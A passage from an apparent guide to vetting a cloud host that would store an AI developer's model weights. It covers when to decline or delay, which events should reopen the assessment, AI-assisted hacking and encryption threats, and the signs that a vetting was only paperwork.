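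Declining makes sense if Larkfield won't disclose who can reach the keys, or if it fails the exercise and disputes the result. The developer gains nothing by declining if it then moves to a host it knows less about. A second host with the same certifications would also start at about 10%, and the developer would have lost months finding that out. The developer could instead delay the release, or keep the newest model on its own machines if its security is better than Larkfield's.

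The developer would probably combine several of the decisions. It would place the older model in the Larkfield data centre that the SOC 2 report fully covers, once Larkfield had passed an exercise. It would add its own key service straight away, and hold back the newest model until Larkfield had made the changes and a second team had tested them.

### When to reopen the assessment

| Event | What to look at again |
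|---|---|
| The developer wants to place a more capable model | The choice of attacker, then every claim |
| Larkfield adds a type of server, a supplier, a landlord or a support office abroad | Scope, staff access and hardware |
| Larkfield, one of its suppliers or a host with a similar design reports a breach or cross-tenant flaw | Tenant separation, keys and detection |
| FedRAMP lists Larkfield as "in remediation", or its auditor leaves | The claims that rested on that assessment |
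| Larkfield misses a repair deadline, or its log feed stops | Detection, and whether to withhold payment |
| A new AI model is much better at hacking | The criminal requirement and the date of the last exercise |
| Researchers weaken a widely used form of encryption | Keys, network links and old backups |

The last two have already happened in 2026. In September, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reported the company's findings about misuse of its models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) emphasizes attackers' ability to work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an attack, more than AI's ability to find new flaws. Defenders are also learning how quickly such models work. CNA's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported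 a US official's statement in June that the model had found certain flaws within hours. The developer should therefore define the criminal attacker by ability instead of headcount, and repeat the exercise with current models.

On encryption, Faisal reports that the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December of a "significant threat" from undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, urged organisations to move to quantum-resistant encryption as soon as possible. The developer should ask Larkfield which of its links, backups and keys still depend on older encryption methods, and when it will replace each one.

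The developer should repeat the assessment at least once a year even if it hears of none of these events, since some may occur without its knowledge.

### Signs that a vetting was only paperwork

Someone who reviews another company's vetting of a host can look for these signs:

- The file refers to "nation-state threats" but doesn't specify an attacker's resources or starting access.
- The evidence for every claim is a certification, and nobody compared its scope with the machines that hold the weights.
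- The weights arrived at the host before the assessment ended.
- The reviewers spoke to the host's sales and compliance staff but not to its engineers.
- Every claim passed, and the file lists no unanswered questions.
- The host promised repairs, but no one at the developer has the job of checking them.
- The people who approved the host can't describe a finding that would have made them refuse.

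One sign alone may have an innocent explanation. For example, a small developer may have lacked the bargaining power to get an interview with an engineer, and a good file would record that the developer asked for one.

RAND's study of US compliance schemes identifies four elements a scheme needs: capable leadership, security requirements, verification and enforcement. Paper vettings usually have only the requirements. Verification can take as little as an afternoon. For example, the developer could plant fake credentials beside its weights at Larkfield, as Dragos did in its prompts to AI services.
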